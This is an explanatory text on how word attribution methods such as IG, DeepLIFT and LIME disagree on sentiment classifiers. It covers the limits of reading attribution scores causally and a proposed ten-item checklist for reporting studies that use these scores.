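Different attribution methods often rank the words of the same text differently. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) measured agreement between methods with Kendall's tau, the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. They used DistilBERT and a BiLSTM (an LSTM that reads the text in both directions), with three training runs and 500 texts per run. The table shows the average agreement with IG on two sentiment datasets.

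| Method compared with IG | DistilBERT, IMDB | DistilBERT, SST-2 | BiLSTM, IMDB | BiLSTM, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradientSHAP | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| LIME | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

A tau of 0.14 means that two methods rank 57 per cent of word pairs in the same order, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Agreement was higher on the BiLSTM than on DistilBERT, though the gap was smaller for tasks that compare two sentences. On those tasks, IG and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.25 to 0.50 on the BiLSTM and 0.06 to 0.22 on DistilBERT. High agreement on a simple network is therefore weak evidence of agreement on a transformer.

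Low agreement between attribution methods doesn't necessarily mean the methods are wrong. Most words in a review have little effect, so their order may be close to arbitrary, yet they make up most of the pairs that Kendall's tau compares. Neely and colleagues show a sentence in which nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", although the average tau between methods was 0.01. They also doubt that a text has one correct ranking of its words, particularly when the label depends on a relation between two of them.

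Sarpong and Commey recommend checking whether two methods measure the same thing before treating a difference between their scores as a real disagreement. Both methods should explain the same output and use the same units (such as tokens or words), the same baseline and the same definition of a missing word. Comparing each method with a more precise run of itself, for example one with more steps, shows how much of the difference is approximation error.

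Unimportant words affect Spearman's correlation between scores and concreteness in the same way as important ones, so two methods that agree on an important word like "technically" could still give different correlations. Computing the correlation with a second method that works differently, such as LIME alongside IG, therefore helps, although agreement would not prove that either is faithful.

### Questions a score does not answer

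A word's attribution score doesn't show why the word matters to the classifier. If "leather" has a high score in a classifier of product reviews, the classifier may associate it with quality, with expensive products or with one brand whose customers are satisfied. "Leather" is also a noun, fairly common and very concrete, and the calculation doesn't divide the score among these properties. Attribution alone therefore can't show whether concreteness or something correlated with it causes the effect. Separating the two requires a test with replacement words that differ in concreteness but are otherwise similar.

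Sarpong and Commey report that published studies have interpreted scores causally, for instance by claiming that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the feature's score. Other studies treated a high score as evidence about the world outside the classifier. But a word can determine how a classifier labels a film review and still do little to explain why people like films.

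A word's score in one text does not predict its score in another, because each gradient depends on the surrounding words. Averaging the scores describes only the texts in the sample. The classifiers of mental health posts that Pall and Yadav tested usually had no top words in common between platforms. To show that a correlation with human ratings holds beyond one dataset, researchers have to compute it again on texts from other sources.

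### What a study should report

Attribution scores depend on so many choices that a reader can't interpret them without knowing the settings. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for any study that uses these scores. The table applies it to a study of words.

| Item | What a study of word scores would state |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The classifier, its training data, the logit or probability explained, and whether scores are for single texts or averages |
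| Features and display | Tokens or words, how the pieces of a word combine, and any absolute values, clipping or rescaling |
| Baseline | Zero, mask, padding or another input |
| Meaning of absence | What replaces a missing word |
| Path or sampling | For IG, the path and the number of steps |
| Mathematical properties | Which ones hold, such as completeness, and which do not |
| Approximation and randomness | The remaining error, random seeds and variation between runs |
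| Randomisation check | The effect of random weights or shuffled labels on the scores |
| Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| Known failures | Those likely to affect this model and method |

Sarpong and Commey offer the checklist as a proposal rather than an accepted standard. They consider dependence on the baseline a fault only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their scores as the only correct ones.

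The checklist covers the attribution scores but not their comparison with human ratings. A study of concreteness would also need to report which ratings it used, how it computed the correlation and what results the control classifiers gave. A study can complete every item and still have unfaithful scores, but readers can see which tests it ran and repeat them with other settings.
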